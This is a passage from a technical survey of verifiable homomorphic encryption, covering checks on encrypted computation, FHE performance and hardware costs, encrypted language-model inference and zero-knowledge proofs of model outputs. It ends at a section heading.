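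The client itself has to evaluate f on unencrypted data, once for lines and 32 times for replication. It therefore saves no computation unless it gives that task to someone who does not collude with the server. In the disease-risk test, outsourcing takes the client about 600 times as much work as running the computation locally. The client outsources because it does not have the risk weights, which belong to a medical institution that does not share them. It can check the result knowing only the weights' labels.

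Both encodings need exact arithmetic. CKKS arithmetic is approximate, so the two sides of the check would differ slightly even if the server were honest. *Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (Zhou and Zheng, 2026) mentions this problem for homomorphic MACs in general and proposes hiding a mark in the noise of a ciphertext, where it survives additions and, in one version, multiplications. The mark can show that someone's data went into a result, but not that the server computed the result correctly.

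### The blind hash

*vFHE* (Lou, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) proposes a check that takes much less computation. The client multiplies a secret vector h by its data matrix A and encrypts the checksum h·A as an extra row of A. The server multiplies the extended matrix by B and returns C = A·B and the checksum row (h·A)·B. The client decrypts both and tests whether h·C equals the checksum row. For a matrix with 100 rows, the extra row adds about 1% to the server's work.

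Suppose A is a column with the entries 2 and 5, B is the single number 6, and h = (3, 4), again modulo 17. The checksum is 3·2 + 4·5 = 26, which reduces to 9. The server multiplies both entries and the checksum by 6 and returns 12, 13 and the new checksum, 3. The client computes 3·12 + 4·13 = 88, which also reduces to 3, so it accepts.

A server that multiplied by 1 instead of 6 would return 2, 5 and 9. The client would compute 3·2 + 4·5, get 9, and accept the result. It would also accept three zeros. The test shows only that the result is A times something, not that the multiplier is 6. For a neural network layer, the server could use any weights and still pass.

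Lou and colleagues discuss a different attack, in which a server that can invert A computes h from the checksum. They propose avoiding invertible matrices or adding a secret error to the checksum. Neither change helps here, because the server never needs h and an all-zero answer passes both versions. The check also rejects correct answers from honest servers if the function is not linear. For example, squaring 2 gives 4, and three times that is 12, but squaring the checksum 3·2 gives 36. The blind hash may catch accidental faults in linear steps, as the checksums that inspired it were meant to do, but it does not protect against a dishonest server.

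The line encoding avoids this flaw because the client itself computes f on the secret values, which ties the check to the right function. A client that wants to avoid that computation needs a proof.

### Proofs made under encryption

In *HELIOPOLIS* (Aranha, Costache and colleagues, 2024), the server runs a SNARK's prover on encrypted data. It proves that the decrypted output is f of the decrypted inputs, so the proof doesn't have to cover relinearisation or rounding. The four-neuron BGV network from the previous section needed about 3.1 million equations when the proof covered its ciphertexts. On plain data with public weights, the same network squares four numbers in each of 4,096 slots, which takes 16,384 equations.

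The method starts from an *interactive oracle proof*, in which the prover commits to long lists of values and the verifier reads a few entries at random. Under encryption, it works as follows:

1. The server evaluates f and keeps the encrypted intermediate results as its witness.
2. It combines them into encrypted polynomials, like L, R and O in the first section, and computes their values at many public points.
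3. It commits to these lists of ciphertexts by hashing them. The hash supplies the random numbers for the rest of the proof.
4. It runs a test called FRI on the lists to show that they come from polynomials of low degree.
5. The client decrypts the few entries that the random numbers select, and makes the usual checks on them.

FRI shrinks a polynomial by *folding* it. The polynomial 3 + 5X + 2X² + 4X³ has even coefficients 3 and 2 and odd coefficients 5 and 4. If the random number is 2, the server doubles the odd coefficients and adds them to the even ones, which gives 13 + 10X. Another fold leaves a constant. If the list did not come from a low-degree polynomial, and was not very close to one that did, the folds would almost certainly be inconsistent with each other, and the client would detect this in the entries it decrypts.

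Folding suits FHE because it only adds encrypted values and multiplies them by public numbers. But those numbers can be large, and multiplying by a large number increases the noise almost as much as multiplying two ciphertexts. A list of 2ⁿ values normally takes n folds in a row. Aranha and colleagues rearranged the calculation to reduce its depth to 1, which requires more arithmetic. FRI also needs a field of about 2²⁵⁶ elements to be secure without interaction. FHE would be unmanageable with a message modulus of that size, so the team split each field element into several smaller numbers and encrypted these separately. Before sending the selected entries, the server repacks them into much smaller ciphertexts, which reduces the client's decryption work by a factor of up to 128.

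Their Python prototype took 43 minutes on one thread to run FRI's commit phase, meaning the folds and the commitments to them. A full proof would take longer because it also includes steps 1 and 2. The encrypted list held 32,768 values of a polynomial with 2,048 coefficients, enough for a computation of roughly 2,000 equations. They estimate that a large server running many threads could finish the commit phase in less than a minute. Checking took less than 0.2 seconds, and they think optimised code could make it up to 100 times faster.

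Garg, Goel and Wang developed a similar framework at the same time. It covers other ways of hiding values from the prover besides FHE, such as homomorphic commitments, but comes without an implementation. Aranha and colleagues point out that its definitions guarantee correct decryption only for fresh ciphertexts, whereas FRI computes on the ciphertexts before they are decrypted. Noise was one of the main obstacles in Aranha and colleagues' own experiments. Gama and colleagues have since extended the approach from FRI to complete proofs, which they call blind SNARKs.

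A server that computes on encrypted data gains an advantage over replication but not over this kind of check, because the check contains no secret test data.

### What the server learns from a rejection

When a client checks decrypted values, whether it accepts or rejects the answer can reveal the data. Suppose one of the inputs is a bit b, encoded as a line whose constant term is b. The server computes the correct result and then adds the encrypted constant term to it. The client accepts if b is 0, because the answer hasn't changed, and rejects if b is 1. A server that can see the client's decision learns one bit of the data per query. The same attack works against a proof made under encryption, because the server can claim that its altered answer is correct, which is true only if b is 0.

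Chatel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the server never sees how the client reacts and that it is "malicious but rational", meaning that it cheats only if it expects to escape detection. To hide its reactions, the client sends a fixed number of unrelated requests at regular intervals, using dummy requests when it has no real ones, and then ends the session. During the session, it cannot complain about a wrong answer or ask for the same computation again.

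| | Proof about ciphertexts | Line encoding | Proof made under encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | Anyone, if the scheme is publicly verifiable | Whoever holds the decryption key and α | Whoever holds the decryption key |
| What a visible rejection reveals | Nothing new, if the scheme is publicly verifiable | Possibly the data | Possibly the data |
| Operations | Those that the proof system covers; maintenance is expensive | All operations of BGV and BFV, but depth is expensive | Maintenance needs no proof, but the prover's own work needs extra depth |
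| Hidden inputs from the server | Possible with zero knowledge | Not possible | Possible with zero knowledge |
| Noise overflow or a faulty evaluation key | Can go unnoticed | Almost certainly causes a rejection | Almost certainly causes a rejection |

The checks on decrypted values do better in the last row, because they would catch an overflow like the one caused by adding seventeen copies in the toy scheme.

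Hidden inputs are a problem for the line encoding because whoever encodes them needs α. In the handwriting test, a separate company encodes and encrypts the network's weights, and the server only computes. In the bank example, the server would have to encode its own weights, and with α it could forge any result. A proof made under encryption would suit the bank better because Aranha and colleagues' method lets the prover contribute a private model in zero knowledge, although the network would have to run on exact integers instead of CKKS.

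The regulator could not check such a proof without the bank's decryption key. Homomorphic commitments could in theory make the proof publicly verifiable, but according to Aranha and colleagues, all known constructions are very inefficient. The bank could instead decrypt the selected entries and attach a proof of correct decryption to each, which would add work for every entry.

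## How much slower is a verified encrypted computation than an ordinary one?

Computing on ciphertexts is slower than computing on plain data, and proving the computation multiplies that slowdown. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data* in March 2026, put the slowdown from FHE alone at thousands to tens of thousands of times on ordinary processors and graphics cards. That is a reasonable middle estimate, but FHE's slowdown can range from about a thousand times to several hundred million, depending on the task.

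### One multiplication and one bootstrapping

An ordinary processor multiplies two 64-bit integers in about a nanosecond. *Let's Talk*, by Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues, gives Zama's own 2026 timings for encrypted integers in TFHE. The timings cover a 184-core server, eight Nvidia H100 graphics cards, and one AMD Alveo V80, which is built around an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture).

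| Operation | 184-core server | Eight H100 cards | One FPGA card |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4-bit bootstrapping | 15.1 ms | 1.2 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 64-bit addition | 96.2 ms | 9.1 ms | 8.4 ms |
| 64-bit multiplication | 363 ms | 32.8 ms | 122 ms |
| 64-bit division | 4.9 s | 514 ms | 912 ms |

The encrypted multiplication takes the server about 363 million times as long as a plain one. It is this slow because one bootstrapping can apply only a small lookup table, usually of 3 to 4 bits according to *Scytale* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026). TFHE-rs therefore stores a 64-bit integer as 32 separately encrypted blocks of two bits. Long multiplication with these blocks takes 528 block products, even when the server keeps only the lowest 64 bits of the result. Most of these products fill two blocks, and each block needs its own lookup, so the server performs 1,024 lookups before it adds the products or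 handles carries.

Larger blocks would make this worse. In *High Throughput Meets Low Latency*, Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues (2026) ran TFHE-rs on a 36-core Xeon processor and measured 8 ms for a 4-bit table but 523 ms for an 8-bit one.

The packed schemes do far better on tasks that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. In tests by Cascudo and colleagues, an ordinary CKKS multiplication took 7.2 ms and acted on 8,192 slots at once, which works out to just under a microsecond per number, or roughly a thousand times slower than plain arithmetic. A program that needs only one of those products still takes the full 7.2 ms.

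Bootstrapping follows the same pattern. TFHE-rs took 2.16 ms to bootstrap one encrypted bit on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. On the same card, Agulló-Domingo and colleagues' CKKS method took 5.24 ms to bootstrap 16,384 bits and apply a lookup table to each. Their ordinary CKKS bootstrapping refreshed 16,384 real numbers in 4.82 ms on an RTX PRO 6000, a server card, but with only about 7 bits of precision and enough capacity for one multiplication before the next bootstrapping. They cite 14.5 ms on a single Nvidia B200 for Cerium, another research system, with about 20 bits of precision and capacity for 18 multiplications.

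### Size and memory traffic

How much encryption enlarges the data also depends on packing, meaning how many numbers share a ciphertext. In one CKKS configuration that Agulló-Domingo and colleagues describe, a ciphertext is two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each. The modulus is a product of 30 small primes, so each coefficient is stored as 30 four-byte numbers, and the ciphertext takes 15.7 MB. A full ciphertext holds 65,536 real numbers, at 240 bytes each. If the bank put only the 82 numbers of one card payment into it, and each originally took four bytes, the data would grow about 48,000-fold.

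A TFHE block is a list of roughly 2,000 numbers of 64 bits each and typically takes about 16 kB. An encrypted 64-bit integer, which spans many blocks, takes half a megabyte instead of eight bytes. Compression can shrink the results sent back to the client by a factor of up to 1,900, according to Plushcap's summary of TFHE-rs version 0.7, but a server has to decompress a ciphertext before computing on it again.

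The evaluation keys are larger still. In the CKKS configuration above, the keys and the fixed tables for bootstrapping take 6.9 GB. An RTX 4090 reads about a terabyte per second from its memory, so reading them once takes about 7 ms, however fast the card can multiply. This is why so much recent work tries to move less data. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues store numbers in 32 bits instead of 64, which works only where low precision is enough. With 64 bits, the same keys and tables would take 12.8 GB. *HEAP*, by Agrawal, Chandrakasan and Joshi, switches from CKKS to TFHE for bootstrapping and reads about 18 times less key data. *TUTTI* offers a key almost 8 times smaller, but bootstrapping is then slower on machines with many cores.

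### Dedicated chips

Chip designers can build arithmetic units for the moduli that FHE uses and place memory close to those units. Some published results are measurements on real hardware, and others are simulations of unbuilt chips. Nearly all results of both kinds come from the hardware's own developers.

| System | Task | Time | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heracles, Intel's chip | One encrypted ballot query | 14 µs, against 15 ms on a Xeon | Measured by Intel in a live demonstration, February 2026 |
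| Alveo V80 FPGA | One 4-bit TFHE bootstrapping | 0.6 ms | Measured by Zama |
| Cerium on eight B200 cards | One CKKS bootstrapping | 7.5 ms | Measured by its developers |
| FAST, a chip design | One CKKS bootstrapping | 1.38 ms | Simulated |
| WHET, a chip design | One CKKS bootstrapping | 0.915 ms | Simulated |

The Heracles chip came out of DPRIVE (Data Protection in Virtual Environments), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Intel's *Encrypted Computing* describes the programme's aim as reducing the run-time overhead of FHE. The chip is about 20 times the size of earlier FHE research chips and is paired with 48 GB of fast memory. In the demonstration, a voter sent an encrypted ID and vote to a database and got back an encrypted answer on whether they matched. For 100 million ballots, this check would take 23 minutes with Heracles and 17 days without it.

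Tom's Hardware reports Intel's wider claim that Heracles performs the mathematical operations used in FHE 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon. A processor is a weak baseline because graphics cards can be much faster. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues' graphics-card code for bootstrapping was 33 to 71 times faster than their code on a 36-core processor. Dividing Intel's range by this one would make Heracles about 15 to 170 times faster than a graphics card, but this is only a rough guide because the two tests cover different operations.

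daily.dev names Niobium, Fabric Cryptography, Cornami and Optalysys as competitors. Niobium (2026) already runs an encrypted cloud service and in October opened several applications for it to outside contributors, including a card-fraud detector and a network-anomaly detector. The announcement gives no timings. Optalysys is developing an optical chip, according to Communications of the ACM. In June, Tian (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reported a Chinese chip that computes inside its memory to avoid moving data, and whose developers claim more than ten times the efficiency of leading alternatives. As of late November 2026, Agulló-Domingo and colleagues wrote that no dedicated FHE chip was commercially available.

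### Why a proof multiplies the cost

A server that only computes can overwrite each intermediate ciphertext after using it. If it must also prove the computation, it has to keep these ciphertexts as its witness and commit to them. A TFHE bootstrapping has up to about 700 rounds, each producing two new polynomials with 1,024 coefficients. That makes up to about 1.4 million numbers, not counting the digits and NTT values in between. A prover like plonky2 extends these lists to several times their length, so that checking a few random entries can reveal a false claim, and then hashes them. This takes far more arithmetic than the bootstrapping itself.

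Rounding widens the gap because a processor can drop a number's low digits in one instruction, while the prover needs range checks. TFHE splits its polynomials into digits in every round, so each round requires these checks for thousands of numbers.

### A worked estimate: 1,000 table lookups

Suppose the bank has 1,000 encrypted merchant codes, each between 0 and 15, and wants the cloud company to replace each code with a risk grade from a public table. In TFHE, each replacement takes exactly one programmable bootstrapping. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

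- A plain lookup takes 1 nanosecond on one processor core.
- The server is the 192-core AMD machine on which Alves, Barbakadze and colleagues, in *Sub Millisecond TFHE Bootstrapping on GPU*, measured 12.3 ms for a single 4-bit bootstrapping and 8,477 bootstrappings per second at full load.
- Proving one bootstrapping occupies a similar machine for 20 minutes, which rounds up Tremblay Thibault's figure for plonky2. The alternative is the five seconds used earlier for HasteBoots.
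- Every bootstrapping gets its own proof, and a 4-bit lookup takes as long to prove as the bootstrappings in those tests.

| Version of the task | On one machine | On 1,000 machines | Slowdown on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 µs | No useful gain | 1 |
| FHE | 0.12 s | 12 ms | 120,000 |
| FHE with plonky2 proofs | 14 days | 20 minutes | 1.2 trillion |
| FHE with five-second proofs | 83 minutes | 5 seconds | 5 billion |

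In this example, the proof adds a slowdown of about 10 million times with plonky2 and about 42,000 times with the faster method, both larger than the slowdown from encryption. The weakest assumption is that one proof uses a whole machine. If the prover left most cores idle, the server could make several proofs at once and the 14 days would shrink. The task also makes FHE look especially slow by comparison, because an unencrypted lookup is among the fastest operations a computer performs.

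Using a thousand machines cuts the delay from two weeks to 20 minutes, but the work still takes 333 machine-hours. At an assumed price of $7 per machine-hour, looking up 1,000 grades costs about $2,300.

The order of the steps also limits the speedup from adding machines. If each lookup needed the result of the one before, the encrypted computation would take about 12 seconds on any number of these machines. But once the server has run the chain, it has the input and output of every step and can prove all the steps at the same time. With 1,000 machines, the bank would wait about 12 seconds for the result and about 20 minutes more for the proofs.

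The speedup from running the evaluation itself on several chips depends on the scheme. TFHE bootstrappings are separate jobs, and Alves and colleagues got 7.9 times as much throughput from eight H100 cards as from one. A conventional CKKS bootstrapping is a single large job whose parts depend on each other. *TUTTI* cites about nine seconds on one core and 1.09 seconds on 32 cores, which is only about eight times faster. Agrawal and colleagues describe an earlier FPGA system, FAB, that ran applications only 20% faster when its designers added more FPGAs.

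The bank could speed up the version without a proof by packing its codes into one ciphertext. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues' method does 1,024 lookups of this size in about 5 ms on one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, and 32,768 in 8.5 ms. But the CKKS proofs by Cascudo and colleagues do not cover bootstrapping, so there is no published proof time to add to these times.

Checking a thousand separate proofs, which total about 200 MB, could take up to 10 seconds. A regulator who has the ciphertexts and the public table could instead repeat the encrypted computation and compare the results. That takes 0.12 seconds on the 192-core machine, or about 23 seconds of processor time. The proofs would save the regulator perhaps half the work or somewhat more, but the server would need two weeks to make them.

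Repeating the computation fails if the table is secret. It also requires both machines to get identical ciphertexts, which is not certain with the floating-point transforms that TFHE libraries often use for speed. A server could merge the proofs into a single short one, as it does with the rounds of one bootstrapping, but Zama has not yet demonstrated this for a whole circuit. *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still called it a challenge to combine FHE and proofs so that checking is faster than computing locally.

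### Which costs have fallen since 2021

In 2021, Zama's first implementation of TFHE took 53 ms on a processor to perform a single bootstrapping for 4-bit messages. By 2024, the company had reached 2 ms on one H100. It has since reached 0.945 ms for 4-bit messages, a 56-fold improvement over 2021, and about 0.8 ms for 2-bit messages.

Much of this speedup came from moving to graphics cards. On the 192-core processor, Alves and colleagues still needed 12.3 ms, only about four times faster than in 2021. Parameters that resist IND-CPA-D attacks also made bootstrapping considerably slower, so part of the progress from Zama's better algorithms and code went into recovering that loss.

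Agulló-Domingo and colleagues, from the University of Murcia and Duality Technologies, develop a competing method and have since run Zama's library. They measured 1.01 ms for 4-bit messages on a B200, with a higher permitted failure rate than Zama's. On the RTX 4090, it took 4.03 ms. They therefore confirmed the one-millisecond figure outside Zama, but it needs a data-centre card.

Better algorithms continue to reduce the work itself:

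- Bergerat, Orfila and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating TFHE with Sorted Bootstrapping Techniques*, reorder the rounds so that the server can skip some of them. They report bootstrapping 1.75 to 8.28 times faster than the traditional method.
- Jain, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *New Techniques for Fast and Shallow FHE Bootstrapping and Beyond*, use secret keys with few non-zero entries and report a gain of 4.5 to 7.5 times over OpenFHE.
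- *TUTTI* refreshes one CKKS value in 4.6 ms on 32 processor threads, where TFHE-rs takes 7.3 ms. It keeps only 6.5 bits of precision and cannot apply a lookup table at the same time.

These gains have different baselines, so they do not simply multiply.

Jain and colleagues also reduce the number of steps that must run in sequence. A standard bootstrapping in the TFHE family passes through more than 500 successive layers of NTTs, while their second method needs three. The total number of operations stays about the same, so the benefit would come on graphics cards and similar hardware that can run many operations at once. The method depends on a new variant of ring-LWE, which cryptographers have had little time to attack.

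Proving has also become faster, dropping from 20 minutes per bootstrapping in 2024 to seconds in 2025. The lattice-based proofs that Deo and Tremblay Thibault presented in June 2026 used less space but were no faster.

Ciphertext size has barely changed, because it depends mostly on the required security level. For 128-bit security with ordinary keys, the modulus can be at most 868 bits with polynomials of 32,768 coefficients, and at most 1,747 bits with 65,536 coefficients. A deeper computation needs a larger modulus, which requires longer polynomials, larger keys and moving more data. Faster chips do not change these limits, which come from the best known attacks on lattice problems. A better attack would lower them.

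## How large an AI model can be run, and proved, under encryption?

By December 2026, engineers had run a language model with 8 billion weights under FHE and proved the output of a model with 400 billion weights that ran without encryption. The largest neural network with both encryption and a published proof appears to have about 300 weights.

### What makes a neural network hard to encrypt

A neural network alternates between multiplying its data by large tables of weights and applying non-linear functions to the results. Almost all current language models are *transformers*, which split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an *attention* step combines information from different tokens, and a *feed-forward* step processes each token separately. Llama 3 8B, an open model from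 Meta that several encrypted systems use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) reviews systems in which the client turns its text into these lists and encrypts them, and the server does the rest.

Matrix products are awkward under FHE because each operation acts on every slot of a ciphertext at once, while a matrix product has to combine different slots. Suppose the slots hold (5, 6) and the matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The server multiplies the slots by the matrix's main diagonal, (1, 4), and gets (5, 24). It then rotates the ciphertext to (6, 5), multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), and gets (12, 15). Adding the two results gives the matrix product, (17, 39). A matrix with 4,096 columns has 4,096 diagonals, and this method needs a rotation for nearly every one. Much of the progress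 since 2024 has come from better ways of arranging the numbers in the slots. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports a layout that needs 7.2 times fewer rotations than one earlier method and 2,521 times fewer than another.

The weights can stay unencrypted, which reduces the computation needed for most of these multiplications. The server still has to encode the weights as polynomials. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who developed an encrypted Llama 3 system called Themis, found that this encoding became the main bottleneck when they applied an older layout to the model. Inside attention, both factors depend on the prompt, so the server has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts.

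The non-linear functions are a separate problem because CKKS offers only addition and multiplication, so the server has to replace each function with polynomials. *Softmax* turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. *Normalisation* divides a list by a measure of its size, which requires an inverse square root. *GELU* and *SiLU* leave large positive numbers almost unchanged and push negative ones towards zero.

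A polynomial approximates a function only over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ reasonably well near zero, giving 1.625 instead of 1.649 at x = 0.5, but at x = −4 it gives 5 instead of 0.018. A wider range requires a higher-degree polynomial, and one extreme value widens the range for every slot. Language models produce extreme values at particular tokens near the start of a text and at particular positions in the lists. Fan and colleagues build on work by Park and others, who handled the first kind by putting a fixed public prefix before the prompt and computing its effects in advance. For the second kind, they multiplied the data and the weights by matching matrices that spread a large value over many positions and cancel out in the result.

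The server can also keep the range small by computing the softmax of scaled-down scores, then repeatedly squaring the results and dividing by their sum. Each repetition has the same effect as doubling the scores. For example, the softmax of (0, 1.1) is about (1/4, 3/4). Squaring these gives 1/16 and 9/16, and dividing by their sum gives 1/10 and 9/10, which is the softmax of (0, 2.2).

Every polynomial adds several multiplications in a row, and each multiplication uses up part of the ciphertext's modulus. With dozens of layers, the server has to bootstrap repeatedly. The placement of these bootstraps affects the total running time, because later operations take longer on a freshly bootstrapped ciphertext, which has a larger modulus. Yu and colleagues optimised the placement for a single layer and repeated it in all the others, which nearly halved the bootstrapping time for Llama 3 8B.

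Chatbots pose another difficulty because they generate text one token at a time. The model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, then the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A server that cannot read the scores can send them to the client, which decrypts them, picks a token and returns it encrypted, but this requires a round trip for every token. Otherwise, the server has to pick the token under encryption. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) adapts a standard sampling method to CKKS. The method adds up the token probabilities in order until the total passes a random number, so a small error can shift the choice to a neighbouring token. The paper orders the vocabulary so that neighbouring tokens are similar, which makes such an error less harmful.

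### Encrypted models so far

The four models that Google published with its HEIR compiler in August 2026 show how much time and memory a small network needs under encryption. The card-fraud detector has three layers and about 19,000 weights, and is small enough to need no bootstrapping. Kun ran it in 2 seconds on one processor thread, 4,000 times the 0.5 milliseconds it takes without encryption. The other three take longer, with 30 seconds for a network-anomaly detector, 5 minutes for a recommender and 20 minutes for a 10-layer network that detects a spoken keyword. These three also need 60 to 90 GiB of memory. Kun's colleagues have since run the recommender in about half a second on a graphics card, only 50 times slower than the unencrypted version, although that version ran on an ordinary processor.

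Work on encrypted transformers began with BERT-base, a model of about 110 million weights that classifies text but does not write it. NEXUS, the first purely FHE-based system for transformers, did not run a model from end to end. According to *MOAI* (2026), THOR, the successor to NEXUS, did, and took 10 minutes for 128 tokens on one graphics card. Lim and colleagues' tutorial also presents Tricycle and Powerformer as end-to-end systems. Powerformer saves time by replacing the model's softmax and normalisation with simpler functions, and the model is trained further to recover accuracy.

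Researchers reached models of 7 to 8 billion weights soon afterwards. Fan and colleagues processed a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B in 366 seconds on one H100, while THOR's method took 1,652 seconds with the same model and card. When generating new tokens, ordinary software keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't recompute them for each new one. Earlier encrypted systems could not use a cache that grows. Yu and colleagues built a system that can, and generated each token in under 100 seconds.

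| Encrypted model | Task | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector, 19,000 weights | One payment | One processor thread | 2 s | Kun |
| BERT-base, 110 million weights | Read 128 tokens | One GPU | 10 min | *MOAI* |
| Llama 3 8B | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s | Fan and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | Write one token | GPU | Under 100 s | Yu and colleagues |

The polynomials' effect on accuracy is less clear than their running time. Park and colleagues added errors of the expected size to an unencrypted Llama 2 7B and found that 12 bits of precision did not worsen its *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That result holds only while the polynomials' inputs stay in range. Fan and colleagues set their ranges from sample texts and compared two large collections. The typical size of the values was the same in both, but some positions in some layers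 differed. They added safety margins, which make out-of-range values unlikely but still possible.

### Belfort's encrypted chatbot

On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort opened an encrypted chatbot called Bel-0 to the public. It runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 cards. De Poorter's *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026) reports a speed of about two tokens per second, after a wait of up to five seconds for the first. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives 1.7 tokens per second. Bel-0 keeps the model's original weights and picks each token under encryption, so the client does no work between tokens, according to Faisal's *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (2026). 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026) reports that WIRED found Bel-0 70 times slower and 600 times more expensive than the same model without encryption.

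The public preview does not yet offer the privacy that FHE makes possible. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can decrypt it. 4Nieuws also relays WIRED's finding that the key is stored on Belfort's own server, so the company could read the conversations. Belfort tells people to use the preview only with test data. Testers have already run the system with their own keys, and later versions are meant to give each user a separate key, but each user will then have to upload about 45 GB of evaluation keys once. Separate keys will not hide a request's arrival time, source address or size from the server.

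The preview also handles only one user at a time, with prompts of up to 128 tokens and at most 513 tokens for prompt and answer together. Belfort attributes these length limits to the encrypted cache, which grows with every token and must stay in the cards' memory.

Belfort also states plainly that Bel-0 does not prove its computation, so a user cannot tell whether the server ran the promised model.

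### Proofs of models that run unencrypted

Other researchers leave out encryption and prove only what a model computed. Their field is called *zero-knowledge machine learning*, although some of its proofs hide nothing.

Models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, and their results can change with the type of processor or the order in which numbers are added. If one token changes, every later token may change too. The prover therefore needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and has exactly one correct result at every step.

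Matrix products take relatively little computation to prove. To check that A·B = C for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a verifier can pick a random vector r and compare (r·A)·B with r·C. This takes about 50 million multiplications, against 69 billion for computing A·B. The proof systems use a related method called *sumcheck*. Non-linear steps take more work because the prover has to justify each one with a table lookup. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax alone took 56 to 64% of the proving time for models of one to two billion weights.

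The models have grown quickly. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 0.8 billion weights, on 16 tokens in 526 seconds with 32 processor threads, or 33 seconds per token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports running the 2024 system zkLLM on Llama 2 7B. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check, and was only 183 kB.

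Two systems from November 2026 prove much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves models with 32 billion weights on a single graphics card. FlashProve, by researchers from Anthropic and several partners, proves Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the purpose as letting a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. The FlashProve figures below are from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and from Solberg's comparison of the two systems.

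| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion weights | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time per token on one GPU | 23 ms | 9 ms, with 24 requests in a batch |
| Proof size for one request | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Checking time on one processor thread | 19 s | 21 s |
| Work compared with ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
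| What the proof covers | Every token of the reply, including random choices | By default, only the most likely next token after the text |
| Does it hide the weights? | No | Yes |

FlashProve's time per token somewhat overstates its speed, because it is an average over every token the model reads, and a single request takes much longer than its share of a batch. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites 58.8 seconds to prove one new token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Sable's main weakness is that each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and so recommends Sable for open models. At public prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents.

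### The proof is about a stand-in

Solberg's proof covers only the whole-number version of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version and the original predict the same next token at 86.3% of positions, and the whole-number version's perplexity is 8.3% higher. The difference matters less on complete tasks, where the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

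An encrypted model would be a polynomial approximation of the original. A server could use 1 + x + x²/2 to approximate eˣ, prove that it evaluated the polynomial correctly at x = −4, and return 5, although e⁻⁴ is about 0.018. The server could not detect the error because it cannot see x. A regulator who wants to rely on such proofs therefore has to test the polynomial version, preferably with unusual inputs that push values towards the edge of their ranges, because tests of the original model would not reveal these errors.

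CKKS noise adds a smaller uncertainty, because a small error can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores.

### Both at once

None of the encrypted language models described above comes with a proof. Both Fan and colleagues and Yu and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol. The proof systems need a prover that can read the prompt.

The largest encrypted network with a published SNARK and measured times appears to be the BGV network that Atapoor and colleagues proved in 2024. It has 100 inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron, which gives 3·100 + 3 = 303 weights.

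Two other results might count as larger, depending on the definition. Chatel and colleagues ran a network for a handwriting task under encryption and checked it with secret values hidden in the data, a check only the key holder can do. Networks for that task usually have at least tens of thousands of weights. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues' proof handles large matrices, but it covers a single matrix product, which is only one layer of a network without the non-linear step.

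Merbaum and colleagues provide both privacy and a check for a model with 72 billion weights, but without FHE. The client does all the non-linear steps itself and sends masked data to the server, which computes only the matrix products. To multiply 5 by the weight 6, for instance, the client adds the mask 8 and sends 13. The server returns 78, and the client subtracts 48, the product of mask and weight, to get 30. Precomputed tables make this subtraction fast even for large matrices. The client spends 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

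Unlike FHE, the method requires public weights, a client with enough computing power for all the non-linear steps, and a message in each direction for every matrix product. These messages limit it to machines with a very fast connection, such as two in the same data centre. The client also chooses the random challenges in the check, so an outsider has no reason to accept the result.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes a check that takes less computation, for systems that already hide the prompt, including those based on FHE. It adds a few extra tokens to the computation, which the client can use to detect a substituted model. This gives some evidence about which model ran, but it is much weaker than a proof of every step. The paper notes that each way of hiding the data allows different attacks. With FHE, one danger is the attack on replication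 described earlier, in which the server computes on test values that it cannot read.

### The gap in orders of magnitude

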